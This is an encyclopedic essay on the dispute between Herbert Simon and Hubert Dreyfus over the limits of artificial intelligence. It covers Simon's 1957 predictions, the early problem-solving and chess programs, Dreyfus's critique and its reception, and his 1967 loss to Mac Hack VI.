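# Herbert Simon and Hubert Dreyfus on the limits of artificial intelligence

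## Simon's predictions of 1957 and the programs behind them

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued from the mid-1960s on that this attempt rested on a mistaken view of the mind and that digital computers could not do much of what people do. Their dispute began with four predictions Simon made in 1957, but the underlying question was older, whether anyone can write down in explicit rules everything a person does in thinking. Later writers have often been imprecise about what each man claimed, although the wording and date of a prediction matter a good deal.

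Simon came to computers from the study of organisations. He held that people in offices never have the time or the information to choose perfectly, so they choose within limits, which he called bounded rationality. By 1954, according to the chapter *Herbert Simon* in *This Could Be Important*, he thought the best way to understand such decisions was to simulate them on a computer. His partner was Allen Newell, a younger man who had studied physics at Stanford. According to *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), Newell took every class that the mathematician George Pólya taught there. Pólya was interested in how people find proofs. His subject was heuristic, which the National Academy of Sciences (2024) defines in its memoir of Newell as "the art of discovery". Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, and at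 the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where Simon taught. J. C. Shaw, also of RAND, was the third member of the team.

### The address of 14 November 1957

Simon made the predictions in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as scheduling production. The society's journal printed the speech the next year under both Simon's and Newell's names because the content was their joint work. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, explained the arrangement with a verse from Genesis in which the voice is Jacob's but the hands are Esau's.

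He told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, those with a numerical goal and a known procedure for reaching it. Most of what executives decide is of another kind. In the long extracts printed by the blog Conversable Economist, Simon's example is an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who "is searching for words, not numbers". Such ill-structured problems had belonged to judgment and intuition. Now, he said, computers could begin to solve them too, and he offered four predictions for the next ten years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted them in full:

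1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

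People who quote the list often shorten it. Conversable Economist ends the prediction about psychology at "qualitative statements", which would cover almost any theory put into words, but Simon included only statements about programs. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) omits the music prediction and says Simon predicted three things "among other things".

Alongside the four predictions, Simon made a wider claim. He said there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that their abilities would grow until the problems they could handle were "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The four predictions had a ten-year deadline, which ran out in November 1967, but he gave this wider claim no deadline beyond "a visible future".

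### What the confidence rested on

In a 1998 email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where the chess prediction had appeared in print. Simon gave him the reference and told him to read the whole article if he wanted to understand the reasons. He added that he would make the predictions again in the same position.

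In the article, Simon supported his predictions mostly by listing programs, though he warned that successful examples "are still very few". One program, by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, had learned to distinguish the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. Another played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and a judge whom Simon trusted had found the result aesthetically interesting. Simon's main example was his own group's program for finding proofs in logic, which the group was also using to predict how people look for such proofs. Each of the four predictions therefore started from work that existed in 1957, and Simon was guessing how fast that work would progress.

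He also had a general reason for the guess, based on the idea of a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often shortens the search for a solution but does not guarantee one. Dreyfus writes in his book that Newell and Simon had watched students solve logic problems and noticed that the students used shortcuts that sometimes failed, such as trying to replace a long expression with a shorter one. An algorithmic program, by contrast, follows an exhaustive method and is certain to find a solution if it has enough time.

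In chess, an exhaustive search runs out of time. A player has about 30 legal moves at a typical turn, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each, which makes 900 sequences. These branching sequences form a search tree, and their number grows exponentially, multiplying by 30 with each further move. Six moves ahead, three by each side, the tree holds 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. A machine that examined a thousand of them a second would need more than eight days to choose one move. If a rule of thumb picked out the seven most promising moves at every turn, there would be 7^6, or 117,649, sequences, and the same machine would finish in about two minutes. But the best move might be among the 23 that the rule discarded. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proposed this sort of selection in 1950, with captures, forcing moves and main threats as the moves worth following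 up.

#### The Logic Theorist

Simon's group first made the idea work in logic. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It started from a handful of axioms and could substitute one expression for another or rewrite a formula using a definition. For example, an early theorem in the book states that if a statement implies its own negation, it is false, or in symbols (p → ¬p) → ¬p. One axiom is (p ∨ p) → p, "if p or p, then p". Substituting ¬p for p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "a implies b" as "not-a or b", so ¬p ∨ ¬p can be rewritten as p → ¬p, which completes the proof.

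The Logic Theorist found the intermediate steps of longer proofs by working backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. There were many such theorems and substitutions to try at each step, so the search tree grew as it does in chess. The program limited this growth by guided trial and error, comparing its current expression with the one it wanted and preferring steps that reduced the difference, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems the group gave it. Newell and Simon named the program as co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected the paper.

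Proving 38 of the 52 theorems was not very impressive as a feat of theorem proving. Dreyfus points out that a program by the logician Hao Wang soon proved all 52 in under five minutes, without heuristics. But Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to know how a mathematician manages to prove a theorem without knowing beforehand how, or whether, it will come out, and for that purpose a method that is sure to succeed is of little interest. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) said that a theory should predict how a person will handle a given task and explain which processes the person uses. A program that solves problems by the same steps as a person would be such a theory, which is where the prediction about psychology comes from. The effort to write programs of this kind came to be called cognitive simulation.

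#### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist worked only on problems in logic. In 1957 the group began to separate its heuristics from that subject matter, which led to the General Problem Solver. The new program cannot have given much support to the speech, since the *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* by Newell and Simon (1958) is dated 30 December 1958, thirteen months after the speech. The report is, however, the clearest statement of how they thought problem solving works.

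Their everyday example, which Dreyfus quotes in his book, is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. In the present state the boy is at home, in the desired state he is at school, and the difference between the two is one of distance. A car can remove that difference, but the father's car will not start, so he has a second problem, with a dead car as its present state and a working one as its goal. A new battery would remove this difference, and a repair shop has batteries. The people there do not know that he needs one, which is a difference of communication that he can remove by telephoning. Once he has called, the remaining problems are solved in reverse order. The shop fits the battery, the car runs, and the boy gets to school.

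Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis and stated its assumptions. The solver must detect the differences between what it has and what it wants. Its operators (the car, the telephone) must each change some features of a situation and leave others alone, so that it can match operators to differences. Some differences are harder to remove than others, so it is worth removing a hard one even if an easier one takes its place. The program used these principles to solve the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river without the cannibals getting a chance to eat the missionaries.

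The two men also tested the program as a model of human thinking. They compared a protocol, a record of what a person says aloud while solving a problem, with a trace of the program's steps, and found that the two matched in part. In 1961 they called the evidence "fragmentary" and the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking, which was much more cautious than the speech. In the nursery-school example, somebody has already done much of the work by deciding that distance is the difference that matters and that cars change it.

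#### The chess programs

The prediction about chess had the least support of the four. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board. It used no heuristics and beat a weak player, and Newell, Shaw and Simon commented that "we can beat a beginner". A year later Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played on the full board, used rules of thumb to prune its search tree, and played two "passable amateur games". Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program followed in 1958. They described it as good in the opening and "not yet fully debugged", and Dreyfus reports that it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Newell, Shaw and Simon rated all three programs as mediocre.

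The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". Nothing he had seen of the RAND program looked like a master's play. Simon and his colleagues saw the same games and drew the opposite conclusion. In 1958 they wrote that the problem-solving power they needed was "only moderate extrapolation" away from existing programs. Ten years was a bold estimate, but extrapolating was sensible if a champion differs from a beginner only in degree. Dreyfus would deny that the difference was only one of degree.

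### Bellman's letter and the reply

The first objection in print came from Richard Bellman, a RAND mathematician and the inventor of dynamic programming, who wrote to the journal in March 1958. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) advised anyone who hoped to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country to follow the "Principle of Optimism", which is "Never make negative predictions." The remark is presumably a dig at Simon, though it also explains why sceptics of the day so rarely predicted failure in writing.

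Bellman's more serious complaint was that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without stating carefully what those terms mean for a machine. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he saw "mysticism" in it. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up the charges against their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. They said they had given no special explanation of the terms because the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

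It was a brave answer, because it could be proved wrong. If they had said that "think" was a manner of speaking, nobody could have refuted them. By insisting on the ordinary meaning, they made a claim about people as well as machines, so any evidence that people think differently from the programs would count against it. Simon never retreated to the figurative meaning. Decades later, when Gigerenzer and Goldstein called the idea of the mind as a computer a metaphor, he wrote back that he did not regard it as one. He considered programs that simulate thought to be psychological theories, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics.

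### "Any work that a man can do"

Another of Simon's forecasts has become at least as famous as the four he made in 1957. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Most people cite the forecast from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, so Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives its deadline as 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, dates the forecast to 1960, which would move the deadline to 1980.

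The text around Simon's "any work" sentence is seldom quoted. Simon was discussing which jobs people would hold in twenty years, and "any work" described what he thought would be "technologically" possible. He wrote that, for economic reasons, people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them: some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting machines with general human-level intelligence.

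Simon's list seems to be a weaker qualification than that. It relies on the principle economists call comparative advantage, under which a party that is better at everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and leaving the rest to others. The list therefore softens his forecast about employment but not his forecast about capability. The distinction mattered to him. When Robert Heilbroner reviewed the book in 1966 and warned of long-range unemployment, a reply in The New York Review of Books defended the book's position that automation had displaced workers from farms and factories but not, on balance, from the labour market.

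### How Dreyfus came to RAND

In the early 1960s Dreyfus was a young assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he taught philosophical theories of knowledge and perception. His students told him that computers had made these theories obsolete. Marvin Minsky's laboratory, also at MIT, was working toward a machine that would know and perceive by itself. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey, RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart as a consultant to assess the work that Newell and Simon were leading there.

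Paul Armer of RAND hired Dreyfus. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer thought he was getting an impartial critic and knew of nothing Dreyfus had already published on the subject. Muehlhauser, however, mentions brief sceptical comments by Dreyfus in a 1962 volume. Dreyfus presented his assessment in an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and the paper that grew out of it compared the field to alchemy. Newell and Simon objected to the paper vigorously. Armer held it back for a time, then decided that an unwelcome conclusion "was no reason not to publish it". RAND issued the paper in December 1965, a little under two years before the end of Simon's ten-year period.

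## Dreyfus's case against the predictions, 1965 to 1972

In the early 1960s, philosophers who wrote about thinking machines mostly asked whether a robot could love, make moral choices or count as conscious. Dreyfus thought they had skipped the question of how far anyone could program a digital computer to do what children and some animals do, such as play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued first that work on all these tasks had stalled, second that it had stalled because people handle them in ways that programs do not, and third that people draw on information that nobody can put into the form a digital computer needs. The third claim is by far the boldest, and a reader can accept the first without it.

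### Signs of stagnation

Dreyfus's case begins with the stagnation thesis, the claim that research in artificial intelligence repeatedly had early success and then ran into unexpected trouble. His first examples were games. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, and Dreyfus thought work of this kind perhaps the most impressive in the field. But checkers is easier for a machine because captures are compulsory and the pieces block one another, so a program can look as many as twenty moves ahead. In chess, the only improvement Dreyfus could find in the nine years since the Los Alamos program beat a weak player was that machines now used a full-sized board, and they played badly on it. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost its five or six recorded games, the last of them to the ten-year-old in October 1960.

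That defeat is weak evidence against the program, because its creators had rated it mediocre. Dreyfus's point that the program had not improved in the five years since is stronger evidence.

On problem solving, Dreyfus could quote Newell, who wrote in December 1962 that most of the difficulties in organising such programs were still unsolved "to some extent". He could also point to a failed prediction. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program to prove geometry theorems, said that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. None had done so by 1963. The most celebrated result of Gelernter's program was a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised it as something the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found the proof credited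 to Pappus, around AD 300, in a history of mathematics.

Machine translation had the quickest start and the clearest failure. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced a mechanical dictionary that replaced Russian words with English ones. American government agencies then spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but by 1963 Oettinger was calling the outlook "grim". The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems without noticing that these were the easy ones. Pattern recognition had little early success. Programs could read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters, but a person usually had to tell them which features to look for.

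A slowdown of this kind may only mean that the work is hard. Dreyfus illustrated the alternative, that the methods could not reach the goal, by noting that a man who climbs a tree can report steady progress toward the moon. He wrote that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near", but that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get. Oettinger, who wrote a friendly preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, remarked that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, where others would see the normal effort of overcoming great difficulties. Dreyfus therefore had to explain why the trouble came where it did.

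### Three things people do

His reason was that people have three abilities that programs lack. He took his evidence for two of them from records that Newell and Simon had published.

#### The undefended rook

One record is a protocol of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that his opponent's rook has no defender. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and take the rook. Dreyfus called this second step counting out, or going through possible moves one by one. He was more interested in how the player came to notice the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, too few to have found the rook by going through everything on the board. The player must have zeroed in on it, seeing at once which part of the position mattered.

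Dreyfus explained this by fringe consciousness, a marginal awareness of things one is not attending to. People notice a clock's ticking when it stops, so in some way they were hearing it before. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a façade because the viewer is dimly aware of the rooms behind it. In the same way, Dreyfus thought, cues from all over the chessboard make one corner look promising or dangerous. He also rejected the idea that the player had found the rook by rapid unconscious counting out, since this would not explain why the unconscious counting stopped there and left the player to work through the rest consciously.

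The question is a good one, but the rook is a poor example, because a program can find an undefended piece without looking ahead. It only has to check each of the opponent's pieces, sixteen at most, for a defender. In 1965 Dreyfus dismissed the idea that the player had made such a check as "Impossible!", but in the book he said only that it would use up too many considerations. Remarks such as "he looks weak over here" supported his case better, because nobody knew how to turn them into a test. The book also reports that MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, once spent fifteen minutes on a move and considered 26,000 alternatives, where a person considers 100 or 200. People are evidently far better than MacHack was at selecting which alternatives to consider, but the comparison doesn't show whether they do it without rules.

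#### Where the student leaves the program

The other record compares a student solving a logic problem with the steps of the General Problem Solver. The student had a statement of the form "if R then not P, and if not R then Q". One rule allowed him to turn "if A then B" into "not A, or B", and back again. He applied it to both halves, then said he should have applied it only to the left, and took back the change on the right. The program also restored the right half, but did so by applying the rule again as a new step. Newell and Simon wrote that nothing in the program corresponded to going back and correcting oneself. At another point, the student considered two forms of a rule together, while the program took them one at a time. Newell and Simon listed five such differences and thought that "a little continuous hindsight" might fix the one about going back.

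Dreyfus compared this to the way ancient astronomers saved their theory by adding epicycles. He thought the student had grasped the rule's purpose in this problem, and so saw that using it again would only undo what he had done. Dreyfus called telling the features of a problem that matter from those that do not "essence/accident discrimination," or insight, a term he took from the psychologist Max Wertheimer.

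Dreyfus found more support in a version of the program that made plans. It had twelve rules for changing logical expressions. Eight were "essential" because they made large changes, such as reducing "P or P" to "P". The other four, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P", were "inessential". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential changes and then filled in the details. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the rules before the program ran. Dreyfus thought that this sorting was the intelligent part, and that a second program written to do it would need its own distinction between what mattered and what did not, and so on without end.

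This shows convincingly who had done the sorting. The argument about an endless regress is less convincing, since a program could measure how much a rule changes the look of an expression. Dreyfus answered that in ordinary life what matters depends on what a person needs, and people often discover what they needed only when they find something that satisfies them.

#### What counts as "danger"

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early anthology on artificial intelligence, had remarked in passing that a programmer would have to specify the meaning of "danger" before a machine could play chess. Dreyfus tried to define it. Whether a piece is in danger depends on which pieces attack it and which defend it. It also depends on whether the capture would expose a king to check or allow a forced mate, and, if the players exchange pieces, on who is ahead and who has the initiative.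 To define some of these things, the programmer must already know which pieces are in danger, so the definition is circular. The programmer can break the circle by leaving out some of these factors, but this makes the machine play crudely, and a machine that considered them all would never finish choosing a move.

A human player avoids the problem by making "danger" only as definite as the current move requires. Dreyfus called this ambiguity tolerance and thought ordinary language depends on it. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and perhaps a mile to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact figure. But the circle is a weaker argument about chess than it seems, because a program can follow the consequences for a fixed number of moves and then stop. How crudely it plays will depend on where it stops. Dreyfus admitted he did not know how complete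 the definition would have to be for good or even mediocre play.

### The racehorse and the infinity of facts

Chess is finite, so in principle a machine could work through all of it, but in everyday situations nobody can list in advance what might matter. Dreyfus's example was betting on horses. He allowed that a machine that knew each horse's age, jockey and past performance might do fairly well, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. If the machine has to examine every such fact to decide whether it is relevant, it will never finish with a single race, and if it leaves them out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person would. Dreyfus called this problem the infinity of facts, after Bar-Hillel's remark that the number of facts people know is "in a certain very pregnant sense,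 infinite".

Bar-Hillel discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and fountain pens are. Dreyfus added that storing every such fact would not be enough, since the machine would still have to find the right one.

The problem is real and does not depend on the speed of the machines of 1965. But Dreyfus concluded from the racehorse example only that the machine would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, and people at the track do not usually know about the goldenrod either.

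### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus used the three abilities to sort intelligent activities by how far each depends on them.

| Area | Example | What it involves | Can a digital computer manage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables; looking words up in a mechanical dictionary | Repetition, without regard to meaning or context | Yes |
| II. Non-formal | Guessing riddles; translating ordinary language | Meanings and contexts that nobody has made explicit | No |
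| III. Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe; checkers | Explicit rules, and few enough possibilities to work through | Yes |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess; go | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to work through | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus thought researchers had succeeded in areas I and III and then expected the same methods to work in the other two. Chess misled them most because it looks formalizable, or fully expressible in explicit, unambiguous rules. The rules of chess are explicit, but to reduce the search, programmers borrowed notions such as a strong position, which people apply using the abilities that belong to area II.

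The line between areas III and IV is weaker than the table suggests. Dreyfus put checkers in area III because a machine could search it deeply enough to play well, which depends partly on the machine's speed. He granted that the difference was one of degree in principle but said it became a difference in kind "in practice". His verdict on chess rests partly on the computers of his day, unlike his verdict on translation, which rests on the nature of the information.

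### The alchemists, and what he did not deny

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" compares the AI research of its time to alchemy. Dreyfus wrote that the alchemists were so impressed by their success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold and would not believe that chemistry could not do it. Feigenbaum and Feldman had written that no argument or evidence showed any insurmountable hurdle on the way to human-level intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their paragraph as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have put it, with the philosopher's stone as the goal, and hardly had to change the reasoning.

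Dreyfus's comparison of artificial intelligence research to alchemy was rude, but more generous than its reputation suggests. He pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold, once they gave up alchemy's methods and worked on the atomic nucleus, so the alchemists' goal was possible even though their method was wrong.

For the short term, Dreyfus advised pairing people with machines. A chess player who focused on the interesting part of the board and left the counting out of possible moves to a computer "would be a formidable opponent". A translator could use a mechanical dictionary. Bar-Hillel and Oettinger had made similar proposals.

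In the long term, Dreyfus expected intelligent machines to need "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing example. One candidate was an analogue device, which works with continuously varying quantities instead of the separate steps of a digital computer, and might use chemical solutions whose electrical properties change. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry, but he ruled this out in practice because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. In the book he said that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent.

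So he denied that digital computers could reach general intelligence by applying explicit rules to explicit facts. It is hard to say whether he denied more than that. In 1972 he considered the possibility that the brain is a large array of randomly connected neurons, like the perceptrons (simple artificial neural networks) of some early researchers. A digital computer could simulate such a network, he wrote, but the simulation would be "in no sense a heuristic program", and so would not support Simon's approach. Little of his case against rules applies to such a machine. Yet in the same chapter he wrote that the biological evidence, so far as it was relevant, counted against using digital computers to produce intelligence at all.

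### What the book added

*What Computers Can't Do* repeats much of the paper and updates its record. For example, Dreyfus could now cite a 1966 government report's finding that there was no prospect of useful machine translation. The main addition is an explanation of why researchers stayed confident despite such poor results. He thought they relied on four assumptions. He said he was criticizing these assumptions and had no quarrel with the technical work.

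The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in separate on/off steps, as a computer's switches do. Dreyfus replied that the rate at which a neuron fires seems to carry information, and a rate varies continuously. The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules. Dreyfus accused Newell and Simon of circular reasoning, because they excused the gaps between their programs and their protocols by assuming that people follow unconscious rules, and then offered the programs as evidence for that assumption.

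The epistemological assumption, that explicit rules can capture all orderly behaviour even if people do not follow those rules, is weaker and harder to attack. Equations describe the planets' orbits, for example, although the planets do not solve them. Dreyfus answered, with an argument he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that one needs to know when a rule applies. If that takes another rule, the second needs a third, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because they are already in a situation that makes the right application obvious. They can even understand sentences that break the rules, such as "The idea is in the pen", said of a promising author.

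The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts independent of one another. Dreyfus thought it the deepest of the four, because a computer has to receive its information as separate items. Marvin Minsky had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dreyfus asked what the elements would be for a chair. Recognising something as a chair means understanding how it relates to the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired. Each of these makes sense only as part of the same way of life.

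In the last part of the book, Dreyfus offered an alternative based on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose philosophy began from how people experience the world as they act in it. He complained that researchers' theories of intelligence took no account of the fact that people have bodies. In his view, a person's bodily skill in dealing with their surroundings comes before detached reasoning and guides it. He argued that the body places a person in a situation, which is shaped by human needs and determines which facts are relevant. A computer has no needs and is in no situation, so a programmer has to state in advance everything that needs and a situation provide for a person. Oettinger wrote in his preface that Dreyfus saw digital computers as limited more by their lack of a body than by their lack of a mind.

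### Williams's objections

Bernard Williams, a Cambridge philosopher, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He had little patience with the record of failures and thought it "not very interesting" to hear again about the ten-year-old. He was more concerned with the three abilities, some of which seemed to him to explain nothing. Solving a complex problem already consists in telling the essential from the inessential, so saying that machines cannot do this only repeats that they cannot solve such problems, without giving a reason. Zeroing in might mean something more, the experience of seeing a problem fall into place. A machine might well never have that experience, but Dreyfus had not shown that it would need to in order to solve problems.

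This objection is serious, especially against Dreyfus's claim about essence/accident discrimination. It is weaker against the racehorse example, because there Dreyfus described a particular obstacle that a programmer would have to get round.

Williams also thought that Dreyfus had conceded too much by allowing that artificial organisms were possible. He argued that if we could build one, we would understand how its structure produced its behaviour, and that a digital machine can model any analogue theory that is precise enough. Yorick Wilks of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1973) wrote to the editors that this concession brought Dreyfus close to contradicting himself, though he saw a possible loophole. The proof that digital machines can model analogue systems covers only systems that fit its definitions, and nobody yet knew whether a digital computer could approximate the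 motions of three bodies attracting one another. Wilks admitted that it was hard to see how three such bodies could simulate a person. Dreyfus had already accepted in 1965 that digital simulation was possible in principle. His remaining objection, an estimate that simulating a brain was hopeless in practice, is a forecast about neuroscience and computing power, which philosophy cannot settle.

Williams also complained that Dreyfus treated intelligence as all or nothing. He asked why a machine should not have a fragment of human intelligence, or the intelligence of a simpler animal. He thought Dreyfus was demanding that machines always be at least as intelligent as people sometimes are.

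Dreyfus replied in The New York Review of Books in June 1974 that Williams had looked for a proof that intelligent machines were impossible, although Dreyfus had explicitly said in the book that he was not offering one. Dreyfus had instead found a pattern in which programs succeeded where somebody could specify in advance the few relevant facts, and failed where nobody could. In checkers only the colour and position of the pieces matter, not their temperature. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could converse about a display of toy blocks because nothing outside the display mattered. Eugene Charniak, also at MIT, had tried, so far without success, to write a program that understood a single episode of a children's story. Dreyfus thought that the story required the machine to understand owning, giving and wanting, which are bound up with the rest of human life. For the same reason he rejected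 the idea of a fragment of intelligence.

Put this way, Dreyfus's claim is better than the stagnation thesis because it predicts where programs will fail, not only that they will. It is also a claim that further programs could refute.

Williams apologised in his reply for not having made it clear that Dreyfus disclaimed any proof, but he doubted that Dreyfus had kept to the disclaimer. He also said his main objection still stood, because many of the arguments were of a kind that could show nothing relevant. His doubt about the disclaimer has some support in the RAND paper, where Dreyfus proposed to show that "near or far off, there does exist a boundary" to progress, and called the non-formal area "totally intractable". By 1974 Dreyfus was asking the optimists to show how a program could either supply the human context or do without it.

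## The answers: a chess game, Papert's memo and Simon's account of intuition

About a year after RAND issued his paper, Dreyfus played chess against a computer at MIT and lost. The game is the best-known episode of the dispute, though people often say it refuted a claim he never made. In January 1968, Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who worked on robots and did not belong to Simon's group, gave a longer answer in his memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Simon later based his own answer on experiments on what expert chess players see when they look at a board.

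### Mac Hack VI

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and a keen chess player, came across a printout from an older chess program while visiting John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. The program was by McCarthy's student Alan Kotok. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt recalls being "horrified by the play". Kotok's program considered the four most promising moves at each of the first two levels of its search tree, then three, then two, and only one at the deepest levels. Greenblatt thought this was plainly wrong. Any rule of thumb for scoring moves will make mistakes, and a program that keeps only the top-scoring move cannot catch them.

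Greenblatt began his own program in November 1966 and had it playing within weeks. According to billwall's *MacHack Attack*, Mac Hack VI used about fifty heuristics and considered 15 moves for itself, 15 replies to each, then 9 moves at each of the next two turns. That makes 15 × 15 × 9 × 9, or 18,225 sequences. Kotok's widths give only 576 sequences, although each is twice as long. Trying all 30 or so legal moves at every turn would give about 810,000 sequences at Greenblatt's depth. Mac Hack also kept a table of positions it had already evaluated, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. In Dreyfus's terms, Greenblatt had improved the program's play largely by having it do more counting out, and had not found a way to make it zero in as a person does.

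The program entered its first tournament in Boston on 21 January 1967. Members of the laboratory took a teletype there in a taxi and connected it to the computer by telephone, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*. Mac Hack lost four games and drew one. billwall reports that by the end of the year it had won 3 tournament games, drawn 3 and lost 12.

In 1967, the year Simon had set for a computer world champion, the best program, Greenblatt's, was a middling club player. Chess for All Ages (2017) found two provisional ratings for it in the United States Chess Federation's lists of that year, 1338 in June and 1493 later. The average was around 1500, and a player 400 points below an opponent has almost no chance of winning. CASTAC gives a much higher rating, 1820, for the program at its best, but Greenblatt remembered that some of its opponents had no rating, which makes such figures hard to calculate.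 Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called it the first program to play "a creditable amateur tournament game", which seems about right.

### Dreyfus at the board

Dreyfus played White and lost in 37 moves, according to the game list *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Papert wrote that he had "the pleasure of arranging" the game. Greenblatt, speaking to the Computer History Museum 38 years later, said that Gerald Sussman, another member of the laboratory, brought Dreyfus over for a friendly game. Both accounts may be true, but Papert wrote his only about a year after the game.

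According to billwall, Dreyfus was already losing when he found a move that threatened to win the computer's queen. The program responded by repeatedly checking him with its queen until it could attack his king and queen at once and force an exchange of queens. Dreyfus's position soon collapsed, and the program checkmated his king in the middle of the board.

According to the same account, Simon watched the game and called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" ("woodpusher" is chess slang for a weak player). It gives no location for the remark, so it is weak evidence that he was in the room. The remark is a fair enough description of the play. Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur", and the chess coach who wrote *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* thought even that was too generous and judged him "simply a beginner".

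SIGART, a newsletter for researchers in artificial intelligence, printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's statement that no chess program "can play even amateur chess". He objected that he had been describing chess programs in 1965, not making a prediction. The full sentence, which he reprinted in his 1972 book, supports him, since it goes on to say that the world championship is only two years away. The description was slightly harsh even for 1965, because the same book mentions that Alex Bernstein's program had played two "passable amateur games" by 1957.

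Dreyfus wrote that a ten-year-old had beaten one particular chess program, Newell, Shaw and Simon's. In the more popular version of the story, which billwall and CASTAC both repeat, he said that no computer could beat even a ten-year-old. Papert complained that the *New Yorker* and other magazines had spread the anecdote about the child's win, and the claim about one program probably became a claim about all computers as people retold it. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* similarly misread Dreyfus as meaning that no computer would ever play amateur chess.

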